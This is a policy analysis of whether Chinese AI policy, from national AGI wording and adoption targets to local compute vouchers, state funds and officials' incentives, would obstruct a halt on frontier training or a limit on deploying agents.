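Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Chinese for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, and officials use *tongyong* for ordinary large models that do more than one job. Johnson treats a ministry meeting in June 2025 about "general large models" as a step in the pursuit of AGI, though the meeting was about modernising manufacturing. The contests he cites in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were for applications. He concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018. He also believes that the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark when it set targets for agents. That is a very loose use of "AGI", since an agent that books trains or schedules a production line would count towards those targets.

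Johnson wrote in 2025 that general AI was an explicit national goal. The document that best supports him, the 15th Five-Year Plan, appeared five months later. It commits the government to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the EUCLERA translation, and to studying whether to build ultra-large computing clusters. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If that is right, Johnson's claim was premature, but he correctly saw where policy was heading.

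The phrase comes at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and other technologies. The next sentence makes "high-value application scenarios" the key drivers of model development, and the following chapter mentions seizing strategic advantages in industrial applications. The planners set no date or budget for general AI and made no ministry responsible for it. They also wrote of "pathways", and Beijing's 2023 measures had sought new pathways through robots and systems modelled on the brain. Laboratories could do some of that work without a record-breaking training run.

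Johnson has shown that parts of the Chinese state want general AI, and the Five-Year Plan makes it hard to keep describing national policy as indifferent to it. But wanting general AI doesn't mean China is locked into pursuing it.

Johnson's claim that the two pillars are inseparable bears more directly on lock-in. If adoption depends on steady progress at the frontier, a halt would put targets with deadlines at risk. Chinese officials see a link between innovation and application. Sun Xin, an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry, described "equal emphasis" on the two in China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025). The NDRC wants applications to drive innovation, which suggests that slow adoption would hurt the laboratories more than a pause in the laboratories would hurt factories.

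Agents are the most likely exception, because small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. Yang may therefore distinguish too sharply between the limits of models and the reliability that factories need. Better models are one way to reach that reliability, although factories can also narrow the task, have a second system check the work, or train an existing model on their own data.

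### A twelve-month halt on frontier training

Suppose that from 1 January 2027 Beijing forbids Chinese laboratories to train any model more capable than the best they have now. They may still run existing models, shrink them to fit on phones and adapt them to particular industries. The ban lasts a year and the laboratories obey it, while American companies continue to train more capable models.

China could probably still meet its 70% target for 2027 if it restrained frontier development. Device makers can sell AI phones and computers with small models that already exist, and robot vacuum cleaners don't need frontier models. Agents would improve more slowly, so some firms might wait before buying them. That could make China miss the target if the government counted agents separately and their adoption was close to 70%.

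Manufacturing officials could still get three to five models deeply used, assemble 100 datasets and select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Most of the 1,000 industrial agents need engineering on the factory floor more than a better general model. The goal of two or three globally influential companies would be harder to meet, because developers abroad could switch to newer models from elsewhere and might not switch back.

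A one-year halt would barely affect the Five-Year Plan's target for core digital industries, because frontier models are such a small part of that sector. The plan's target for research and development spending is growth of more than 7% a year. That spending was about 3.9 trillion yuan in 2025 (2.8% of a GDP of 140 trillion yuan), so a halt would have to cut it by 39 billion yuan to lower a single year's growth by one percentage point. That is nearly half the size of the whole market for models and software frameworks. At 2025's growth rate of 9.1%, even a cut that large would leave growth above the target. The plan also calls for exploring pathways towards general AI, and a halt would close the most obvious one for a year but leave the others open.

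After the halt, China would have three years left to reach 90% adoption by the end of 2030. Better agents arriving some months late might make that harder, but so might many other things, such as a weak economy or a shortage of memory chips. The 2035 goal is too distant and too loosely defined for a one-year halt to affect it much.

The ambition to lead the world by 2030 would be set back most. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind in December 2026. If Chinese laboratories had not advanced beyond that level by the end of 2027, they would be 16 months behind and would need more time to train a successor. The gap could keep widening if American companies used their better models to speed up their own research.

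So a year's halt would seriously damage China's rank but barely affect its adoption figures. A much longer halt would be harder to reconcile with AI Plus. By 2030 many of the easy uses may be in place, and the firms still without AI may be those whose work today's agents can't do reliably. The lack of better models would also hold back science, the programme's first field, sooner than it would most factories. The State Council wants AI to speed up major "from zero to one" discoveries, and an old model that can inspect car doors may be little help with those.

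### A limit on deploying agents

Limiting deployment is a milder restraint than halting training, but it would conflict directly with the adoption targets. For example, Beijing could let laboratories train any model during the same twelve months but forbid any new use of agents that act without a person's approval at each important step.

How badly this would hurt the 70% target depends on the missing definition. If the government averages the rates for terminals and agents, agents would have to reach 40% by 2027 and 80% by 2030, even if every terminal qualified. A year without new deployments could easily make them miss the 2027 figure. If the government instead counts anyone who uses either a smart terminal or an agent, it could meet the target with phones alone. Officials who wanted to save face could choose the second method.

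They would have a harder time hiding the effect on manufacturing, where the plan sets a target of 1,000 agents. Factories, software companies, phone makers and the ministries with sector plans would have reason to complain, whereas a halt on frontier training would mainly affect a few laboratories and their suppliers. The timing would also be awkward, because Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre under the NDRC, said in August 2025 that the next one to two years were a "critical window" for deployment, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). Some of the lost uses would have made people safer, such as machines that do dangerous work in mines.

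China's rank would fall much less than under a halt, at least at first, because Chinese laboratories could keep pace at the frontier while their customers waited. Over time, the laboratories would lose income and what they learn from seeing how customers use their agents.

Beijing could reduce the conflict by licensing agents instead of banning them. The manufacturing plan already calls for a system to manage agents by category and grade, and for ways to register them, verify their identities and control what they can access. Inspectors who reviewed four applications each working day could cover all 1,000 industrial agents in a year. Regulators could then refuse the few agents capable of breaking into computer networks and approve most of the rest. This would barely affect the adoption figures, because a penetration rate counts agents equally regardless of their capabilities.

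## Local compute subsidies and state investment funds

Cities, districts and provinces do much of China's public spending on AI. They pay part of companies' compute bills, offer data centres cheap electricity, buy shares in AI firms and invest in server halls. Whether this spending creates lock-in depends on who receives it and what they would lose under restraint.

### How a compute voucher works

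A compute voucher is a local government credit that pays part of a firm's bill for rented compute. Shenzhen, the technology hub next to Hong Kong, calls its version a "training voucher". It covers the training of large models and the test runs that check the results, but not running a finished model for customers. The city's science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), operates the scheme in five steps:

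1. A company, university or research institute in Shenzhen signs a contract with an approved compute provider and spends at least 500,000 yuan a year. The bureau approves only providers that can supply 300 petaflops (300 quadrillion calculations a second) and keep logs of usage.
2. The customer sends the bureau the contract, its audited accounts and an explanation of what the compute is for.
3. The bureau issues a voucher for up to half the value of the contract, or up to 60% if the company is less than a year old. No customer can get more than 10 million yuan a year.
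4. The provider supplies the compute, and the customer pays its own share of the bill.
5. The provider sends the bureau its invoices, records of the work and evidence of what the training produced. The city then pays the provider.

Under the bureau's payment rules for 2026, the provider and the customer must have no ownership ties, and the city pays its share of the final bill rather than of the original contract.

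Suppose a three-year-old company signs a contract for 12 million yuan and receives a voucher for 6 million. It trains less than it planned, and the final bill is 10 million. The city pays the provider 5 million and the company pays the rest. If the company had been founded six months ago, the city could have paid 6 million of the same bill. The cap applies to a bill of 30 million yuan, so the city would cover only a third of it, and it would cover 1% of a bill of 1 billion.

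Other cities pay a smaller share. Shanghai's economic commission, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2025), announced 600 million yuan in vouchers in July 2025. Hangzhou's city government (2024) subsidises Chinese hardware more than foreign hardware. A development zone in south-east Beijing, 北京经济技术开发区 (2026), counts only the rental of AI chips, not storage or networking.

| Place | Share of the bill | Yearly cap per firm | Budget | City's share of a 10 million yuan bill |
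|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Up to 50% (60% for new firms) | 10 million yuan | See below | 5 million (6 million) |
| Shanghai | Up to 30% | None stated | 600 million yuan | 3 million |
| Hangzhou | Up to 30% on Chinese hardware, 20% on other | 8 million yuan | 250 million yuan a year | 3 million or 2 million |
| Beijing zone | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan a year | 3 million |

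Shanghai and its districts can together pay the full cost of renting compute for up to a year, with priority for small, young firms. In July 2026 the city also offered up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent compute for industrial models and agents, according to Yicai Global (2026). Hangzhou can lift its subsidy cap for makers of generative foundation models. That could help DeepSeek, which is headquartered there, but the subsidy budget for the whole city is only 250 million yuan a year.

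Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). Together the four budgets come to about 1.45 billion yuan. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) puts planned investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, or about 760 billion a year, some of it for ordinary telecoms networks. The four budgets equal about 0.2% of that annual figure. They also expire, with Shenzhen's measures set to last two years from December 2024 and Hangzhou's ending in December 2027, so a city could stop paying by not renewing them.

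Vouchers may help a start-up with a 10 million yuan computing bill a great deal, but they matter very little to a frontier laboratory. A company that trains on its own chips or its parent's can't use Shenzhen's or Shanghai's vouchers.

### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

The provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut large data centres' electricity bills by up to half if they run on Chinese chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Centres that use foreign chips, including Nvidia's, don't qualify. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025), which credits the Financial Times, reports that Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips that September. Most of the Chinese replacements, from companies such as Huawei and Cambricon, use more electricity for the same work, and technology companies had complained about the cost.

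Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies* reports that the discount brings electricity prices down to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and that cash grants are large enough to run a data centre for about a year. A centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. If 0.4 yuan is half the normal price, the centre saves about 350 million yuan a year, more than Hangzhou's voucher budget for all its companies.

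Other subsidies also favour Chinese chips. The Beijing zone refunds cloud companies up to 10% of the price of Chinese AI servers, and Shanghai's cloud computing plan (2025) sets a target of supplying more than 70% of the city's AI compute with domestically controlled technology by 2027. Local officials have therefore tied AI spending to a second national goal, independence from American suppliers. A halt on frontier training would deprive Chinese chipmakers of some of their most demanding customers while they are still trying to catch up with Nvidia. They could object on grounds of national security as well as lost sales.

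### The state as a shareholder

Local governments also invest in AI companies through venture funds. The best evidence on these funds comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which combines two commercial investment databases with China's company register. State funds often invest in other funds, so the economists traced ownership through four layers, enough to link more than 90% of the investments to particular firms. The data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 firms.

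The funds invested $912 billion across all sectors in the decade to mid-2023. About 23% of this, or roughly $210 billion, went to AI firms. The definition of an AI firm was broad, covering 1.4 million companies whose registration records suggested a link with AI, and very few of them can have been near the frontier.

Beraja and colleagues found that state funds were spread more evenly across the country than private ones, with a larger presence in poorer inland regions. The state funds backed companies that had produced less software before the investment, but whose output then grew faster than that of privately backed companies. Some of this faster growth may reflect the lower starting point, since a firm with two products can double its output by releasing two more. The number of software products is also a poor measure of a model's quality.

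Of the AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71% got the government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues think private investors take direct investment as a sign that a company suits government policy.

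This pattern could help a government that wanted restraint. A state agency usually runs the fund and can veto its investments. If state funds stopped backing companies that train frontier models, private investors might well do the same. But governments put tax revenue and proceeds from land sales into these funds, and state-owned companies and banks often contribute too. All of these contributors lose money if the companies the funds invest in fall in value, and they have better access to officials than most shareholders do.

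Local governments' financial stakes in AI are growing. Shenzhen announced a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics in February 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025). The city's Longgang district is exploring ways to give companies compute in exchange for shares. If it did this, the district would supply start-ups with compute while also owning part of them and acting as their local government.

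China also has two large national funds. The National AI Industry Investment Fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and Shanghai's commission wants its local funds to invest alongside it. In March 2025 Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, announced a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, intended to draw in about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. It started work that December with a limit of 50 million yuan on most single investments. The limit spreads the state's money across many young companies, few of which could afford to train a frontier model.

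### How much compute sits idle

Local governments are still building computing facilities. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a plan to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small town in the southern city of Dongguan. The county of Jiashan, next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre designed partly for training new AI models. Some experts told Chen they feared overbuilding.

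The most dramatic estimate of idle capacity is also the least reliable. A report by the bank JPMorgan mentioned that as many as 80% of China's data centres might be standing idle. Guancha (2026), a Shanghai news site, objects that this mixes AI computing centres with conventional data centres. It gives lower but still striking figures for AI compute:

- The research institute of the server maker Inspur calculated that AI computing centres use about 30% of their capacity on average.
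- Sources told Reuters that some data centres use 20% to 30%.
- At one centre in western China with about 1,000 AI chips, less than half the rack space held equipment, and the installed servers ran at under 30%. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate.

These figures may not measure the same thing. Guancha distinguishes five kinds of utilisation: how much rack space is full, how many machines are switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work goes into useful training, and how much of the capacity earns money. A centre can do well on one and badly on another. For example, its chips might be busy but do less useful training because faulty networking makes them wait for one another.

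Even so, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and the state telecoms companies are short of capacity on their best clusters, according to Guancha. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. The supply of chips doesn't match demand in type, location or timing.

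Some compute vouchers are now meant to bring idle machines into use. After supporting the supply of compute, Yuzhong district (2025), in the south-western city of Chongqing, had to support demand as well. It subsidises users of approved public platforms under a heading about "absorbing" compute resources.

### Beijing's curbs on duplicated projects

Xi criticised the rush in July 2025, asking at a conference on urban policy whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. By then the NDRC and two other national bodies had ordered a count of the country's compute. Shanghai's notice on the count (2025) required companies to report sites they had built, were building or planned, along with the number of chips, the share of those chips that were Chinese, and how much of the rack space was in use. That summer, Reuters reported that Beijing had also barred local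 governments from small data-centre projects and begun to require minimum rates of use.

The 15th Five-Year Plan called for the "orderly development" of computing infrastructure. In July 2026 the NDRC and the energy regulator required developers to plan new data centres together with renewable power, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

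Beijing made all these rules to prevent waste, match supply with demand and save energy. None of them limits what a laboratory may train, and they have not reduced China's total AI compute. China Daily reports that the country had 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. (An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.) The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, which requires growth of about 40% a year.

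Xi asked about duplication, but the ministry then set a national target that somebody has to meet, so a county that expands its data centre can argue that it is helping. The island in Shatian therefore does not prove that local officials ignore Xi. The episode would be much better evidence of lock-in if Beijing had told local governments to build less compute overall and they had kept building.

### Who would lobby against restraint

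A halt on frontier training would free a surprisingly small share of China's compute. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law on frontier models applies. If it lasts 90 days and uses the chips at 40% of their maximum speed, it needs

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second,

or 32 exaflops. That is about 1.5% of the June total, if the ministry counts in 16-bit arithmetic as Shenzhen does. Laboratories also use compute for experiments and failed runs, so the full effect would be larger. Five such runs at once would still take up less than 8%.

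Most owners of half-empty centres would not lose business directly from a halt to frontier training, because frontier laboratories have little use for their centres. Guancha points out that a cluster of 1,000 chips with poor networking can do less than a well-tuned one of 200. The owners might suffer indirectly, because a halt would leave the best clusters free to compete for ordinary customers. A limit on deployment would hurt them more, since they are counting on factories, hospitals and software firms to use their machines.

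State firms have more at stake. China Mobile alone has contracts for AI data centres with more than 7 gigawatts of capacity, China Daily reports, and its general manager has promised more investment in AI and chip companies. The central government controls China Mobile, so it can order the company to accept the losses from restraint. The government has less direct control over Huawei, Cambricon or the private investors who followed state funds into AI.

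Many start-ups rent cheap compute, and they are popular with local officials, but a cap set at frontier scale would not restrict most of them. They might even gain from one, because the large laboratories would compete less for scarce high-end chips. The spending creates a lobby against restraint, but many of its members would have little reason to resist a limit on a few very large training runs.

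### Whether Beijing could switch the compute off

The same subsidies give the state information that a regulator would want. Under the 2026 procedure of the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会), a firm claiming a voucher must list the type and number of chips for each training job, the size of the model, the amount of training data, and the start and end times to the second. Auditors check the bills, and inspectors can ask to see the original computer logs.

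The commission includes a sample form with made-up entries, one of which shows how useful such records could be. The model has 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trains on 25 billion tokens (pieces of text). A standard rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six to estimate the training compute:

6 × 9 billion × 25 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 operations.

This is about 1/70,000 of the California threshold. An inspector could check the answer against the hardware. The entry lists about 1,520 chip-days on Nvidia's A800, enough for up to 4.1 × 10^22 operations, or 30 times the estimate. Efficient training would use perhaps a third to a half of that maximum, so on a real form the gap would suggest either that the run was very inefficient or that the firm had understated the size of its model.

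Local governments are also connecting data centres to platforms that can assign work to them. Guangzhou's draft compute measures would put more than 80 of the city's planned 100 exaflops under a municipal platform by 2027. Shanghai's Pudong district proposed rewards for builders who install at least 1,000 chips and accept the authorities' scheduling, and Jiangxi province pays its vouchers through a provincial platform. In September 2026 the industry ministry said it had achieved coordinated monitoring of compute nationwide.

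Subsidies can also carry conditions. Shenzhen's industry bureau (深圳市工业和信息化局) helps companies pay for AI models only if the developer has filed them with the CAC. The city's science bureau lists AI among the fields in which providers may have to show an ethics approval to claim voucher money. A city could add a test for dangerous abilities to either set of conditions without setting up a new agency.

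All this makes restraint easier for the state to enforce than it was a few years ago, but there are large gaps. A platform that sends jobs to spare machines doesn't necessarily let officials stop a job that is already running. A national monitor that records total capacity could easily miss one run that takes up 1.5% of it. Firms file the detailed forms to get a subsidy, and frontier laboratories training on their own chips have no need to file them. Shanghai also encourages its cloud companies to explore building abroad, where Chinese inspectors would have much less power.

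Idle centres are a further weakness, because an owner who loses money every month might rent machines to a banned project without asking many questions. Poor networking limits this kind of evasion, since a dozen remote centres joined together would not work like one good cluster. A laboratory could still use them for smaller experiments.

Beijing can also shut down whole data centres, as it showed when it banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. But cutting the power to a centre would also cut off the hospitals and factories that use it, and they would complain at once. To single out frontier training runs, Beijing could require every laboratory with a large cluster to file the form that Shanghai already requires from start-ups claiming back 30% of the cost of renting computing power.

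## Growth targets and the careers of local officials

City officials would have to help enforce any limit on AI training, and their superiors also expect them to keep the economy growing. The central government's GDP growth target for 2026 is 4.5–5%, according to the State Council of China, compared with "around 5%" in the previous three years. Premier Li Qiang said the new range would leave room for structural adjustments, risk prevention and reforms, as Jiemian's *China sets 2026 GDP growth target at about 4.5%–5%* reported. The leadership has therefore accepted slower growth for the sake of other aims, although the risks it has in mind are probably in property and debt.

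The 15th Five-Year Plan sets no growth rate for the years to 2030. In EUCLERA's translation, the planners promise to keep growth "within a reasonable range" and to set a target each year in light of conditions. They link this to the more precise goal of doubling GDP per head between 2020 and 2035, which takes growth of 4.7% a year (2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047). The economy had grown by about 30% by the end of 2025, so growth would have to average about 4.4% a year over the next ten years ((2 ÷ 1.30)^(1/10) ≈ 1.044). Because the population is shrinking, total GDP could grow slightly more slowly, at perhaps 4.2%, and still meet the goal.

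At the bottom of the 2026 range, growth would be only about 0.3 percentage points above that pace. Growth usually slows as a country gets richer, so the planners would presumably like to build up a larger margin before the 2030s. But GDP growth is an anticipatory target, and the government sets a new one each year. It could lower the target after deciding to restrain AI, and it would not have to account for the doubling until 2035.

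### How much growth comes from AI

China needs new sources of growth because its property sector has slumped. Goldman Sachs' *China's economy expected to grow in 2026 amid surging exports* estimates that the slump took about two percentage points off growth in both 2024 and 2025, and forecasts that this drag will shrink by half a point a year. Household spending is not making up the difference, and China's planners describe demand as "sluggish". Newer industries have filled part of the gap. The Swiss bank UBS estimates that innovative "new economy" sectors made up 15–20% of GDP in 2024 and produced about a quarter of growth from 2020 to 2024.

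AI itself adds much less to GDP growth. Lu Zhe, chief economist at the brokerage Soochow Securities, estimated its contribution in two ways in Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026). A method based on AI investment and imports gives about 0.3 percentage points for both 2025 and 2026. A method that traces sales between industries gives 0.4 points for 2025, and 0.4 to 0.5 for 2026 if the core AI industry grows by 20–30%. In Goldman Sachs' *What advanced AI means for China's economic outlook*, economists forecast that generative AI will add 0.2 to 0.3 points by 2030. They had expected only 0.1 points before DeepSeek's success, but they did not raise their forecast for overall growth.

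Much of AI's current boost to China's growth comes from hardware exports. AI-related products made up 20.3% of exports in 2025, according to Citigroup, which counts power equipment and consumer electronics as well as chips. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that such exports added 1.1 percentage points to nominal GDP growth (growth before adjusting for inflation) in the first four months of 2026, up from 0.4 points in 2025. It attributes the boom partly to American spending on data centres.

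If China alone halted frontier training, foreign customers would still want those products. The direct loss at home would be small too. If the 84 billion yuan business in models and frameworks stayed flat instead of growing 40% a year, China would forgo about 34 billion yuan in the first year, or 0.02% of GDP. Companies would probably also spend less on data centres, and Yang Chao, the State Council researcher, told China Daily that AI's short-term contribution to growth depends on investment in computing infrastructure. But even if the halt removed a quarter of the contribution Lu estimates, growth would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

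A joint halt with the United States could cost China more than stopping alone. American laboratories would need fewer new data centres, so Chinese factories would lose some orders. If AI-related exports stopped growing, China would lose the 1.1 percentage points they now add to growth. The actual loss should be much smaller, since people would still buy consumer electronics and American companies would still need machines to run existing models. A joint halt would conflict less with China's ambition to lead than stopping alone, but the risk to exports still complicates the case for restraint by agreement.

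Leaders' beliefs about AI's long-term effect on growth may matter more than any of these estimates. Lu mentions forecasts that AI could raise China's potential growth rate by 3.5 percentage points by 2035, more than ten times Goldman's figure for 2030. Lu attributes them only to "some institutions", so they are weak evidence about the economy. But a leader who believed them would see a long halt in AI development as a threat to the goal of doubling income by that same year.

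### The contest for promotion

Growth may also decide a local official's career. Higher levels of the Party appoint the top officials in each province, city and county. They can't easily observe how well a mayor governs, but they can compare the growth of similar cities. If they promote the mayors with the best figures, every mayor has a reason to court investors and copy what works in nearby cities. Economists call this a promotion tournament, and some credit it with much of China's rise.

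In the classic study, *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's time in office mattered more than growth in any single year. If superiors still judge leaders this way, a short halt should do little harm to a career. A leader who loses one percentage point of growth in one year out of five lowers the average by only 0.2 points.

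Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, looked further down the hierarchy, at Party secretaries and heads of government in provinces, prefectures (roughly, cities) and counties who took office between 1999 and 2007. They found that economic performance counted for more in promotions at the lower levels, even after they allowed for political connections. They argue that this suits the Party's leaders, who get growth from lower-level officials while keeping potentially disloyal rivals out of top posts.

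Other researchers found less support for the theory. *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, by Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, studied provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009 and found that growth and promotion went together, but more strongly for leaders who had once worked with top politicians. *Meritocracy or Patronage* covered provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that work ties with central leaders improved the chances of promotion, but economic performance did not. Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023), in *Does performance competition impact China's leadership behaviour?*, used city data for 2000 to 2015 and found that competition for promotion did not change how much effort officials made.

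Most of these data end before Xi took over the Party in late 2012, and only about a fifth of the period covered by *Meritocracy or Patronage* falls under him. Growth probably still helps the careers of county chiefs and mayors more than those of provincial leaders, who need the trust of the people around Xi, but this is a guess based on older evidence.

### How AI targets multiply on the way down

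Targets tend to rise at each step down the hierarchy because officials want a margin of safety and a chance to stand out. The national target is 70% AI adoption by 2027. Chongqing's AI Plus action plan, from December 2025, commits the city to passing 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027.

Local governments also set targets for the size of their AI industries. The figures below come from CSET's translation of Guangdong's measures, Taibo Network's *Liaoning* (2025), Jiemian's *Zhejiang targets 1 trillion yuan in AI industry revenue by 2027*, the news site GMT8 Press for Jilin, and the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026).

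| Place | What it counts | 2025 (yuan) | 2027 (yuan) | 2030 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | Core AI industry | over 300 billion | | |
| Liaoning | Core AI industry | | 100 billion | |
| Zhejiang | Core AI revenue of larger firms | | over 1 trillion | over 1.2 trillion |
| Jilin | Core AI revenue | | 40 billion | over 100 billion |
| Chongqing | Core smart-economy industries | | | over 250 billion |

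Zhejiang alone aims to reach by 2027 the figure that the 2017 plan set for the whole country in 2030. To meet its targets, the north-eastern province of Jilin would have to grow its AI industry by 36% a year between 2027 and 2030. Local governments count different things, so their figures are hard to add up, and local officials have much the same freedom as Beijing to choose a flattering measure.

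Most of these targets don't depend on frontier training. Liaoning also aims to have more than 5,000 petaflops of compute, breakthroughs in over 100 core technologies and more than 300 larger AI companies by 2027, according to *Liaoning Sets Overall Goals for AI Industry Innovation and Development* (2025). If the province used all 5,000 petaflops for one training run of 10^26 operations, at 40% of the chips' maximum speed, the run would take about 580 days. Xinhua describes Chongqing's priorities as robots and industry-specific AI agents. Officials in both places would have little reason to oppose a cap on large training runs, but a limit on deploying agents would threaten targets they have promised to meet.

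The central government is widening this difference. In October 2026 it encouraged eastern regions to develop core AI industries and steered central and western regions towards work such as data labelling and making smart devices, according to Securities Times' *事关AI，国务院办公厅重磅发布* (2026). If regions follow this division, few local governments will have a frontier laboratory to protect.

### Whether officials would shield a laboratory

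The local governments that have a major AI laboratory are unusual. Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance have their headquarters in Beijing, and MiniMax has its in Shanghai. Both cities rank as provinces, and their Party secretaries normally sit on the Politburo. *Meritocracy or Patronage* suggests that leaders at that level would gain little from extra growth and could lose a great deal by defying Xi. District officials below them have more to gain from growth, since one successful laboratory can transform a district's economic figures. The leaders of Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, also have more to gain, in a province that has promised a trillion yuan of AI revenue by 2027.

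Local officials with growth targets to meet could obstruct a central limit on AI without openly refusing to enforce it. They could tip off a company before an inspection, classify a training run as routine work for industry, or argue that the rule needs a local trial first. There is no documented case of officials doing this for a frontier laboratory, which is unsurprising because Beijing has never imposed such a limit. The central government could also bypass local officials by sending its own inspectors, since it would have only a handful of companies to watch. It can't do this with thousands of polluting factories.

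Local officials' actions would also depend on whether safety counts when superiors judge their work, and there is no sign in public documents that frontier AI safety does. Chongqing's 2030 goals include a "basically sound" system of safety governance and regulation, alongside one numerical target for industry and one for adoption. The safety chapter takes up four of about 64 pages in a draft of a related plan, the Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*. An official who meets the industry target can show superiors the result, but has nothing similar to show for money spent on safety and may have moved to another post before a dangerous model causes any harm.

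Beijing could change local officials' incentives by adding AI safety to their performance assessments, as it did with energy use in 2007. It would need something to measure, such as the share of large training runs that a city had registered and tested. Officials might then report every run they already knew about and avoid looking for others.

### Unemployment below 5.5%

Local leaders have to keep promises on employment as well as growth. The Five-Year Plan sets an anticipatory target of keeping urban unemployment below 5.5%, and the government wants more than 12 million new urban jobs in 2026. *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026) reports that unemployment averaged 5.2% in 2025. The urban workforce is roughly half a billion, so the 0.3-point gap between that rate and the 5.5% limit amounts to about 1.5 million people.

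Young people are much worse off, with unemployment that reached 18.9% in August 2025 and was still 16.9% in March 2026, according to Scanlon's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026). Weak hiring and the property slump explain some of this, and nobody has shown how much is due to AI. Still, The Economist's *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026) cites a state think tank's finding that the share of workers who fear AI might replace their jobs rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

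The worry about jobs has reached people who advise the government. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade. Early in 2024 they ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth. Two years later they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five, which included catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and a dozen people can't represent a bureaucracy, but the change is large.

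### The robotaxis of Wuhan

Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan, in central China, where the technology company Baidu was expanding a fleet of driverless taxis. In late June 2024, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but the lines on robotaxis caught the public's attention. About two weeks later, a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not badly hurt, and the argument became a top subject on Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but found no record of it.

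According to Scanlon, drivers petitioned the city to restrict the service, and the authorities then froze approvals for several months, both for Baidu's new vehicles and for its expansion into other cities. This is the closest thing to a test of whether officials will shield an AI company from pressure, and they did not shield Baidu. But a few thousand angry drivers can embarrass a mayor in a way that a dangerous model in a data centre can't, so the same officials might behave differently over frontier training. The freeze was also brief, and robotaxis were still running in Wuhan in March 2026, when more than a hundred suddenly stopped and stranded passengers, some for up to two hours.

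Scanlon heard of a similar case from a single industry representative, who said that the delivery company Meituan limited its driverless vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers.

### The employment measures of 2026

Chinese authorities have since turned concern about jobs into policy. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised a ruling that a company could not dismiss a worker merely because AI had taken over the job. The reasoning was that a firm adopts AI by choice, so it can't treat the change as an outside event that cancels a contract. In June 2026 the State Council issued a five-year employment plan. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority* describes the plan as an order to monitor how AI creates and destroys work.

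The State Council's General Office went further in October with guidelines setting out 18 tasks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The guidelines include a mechanism for assessing AI's risk to jobs. Officials are to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, and to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The General Office also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", warning affected workers in advance and helping them find new roles.

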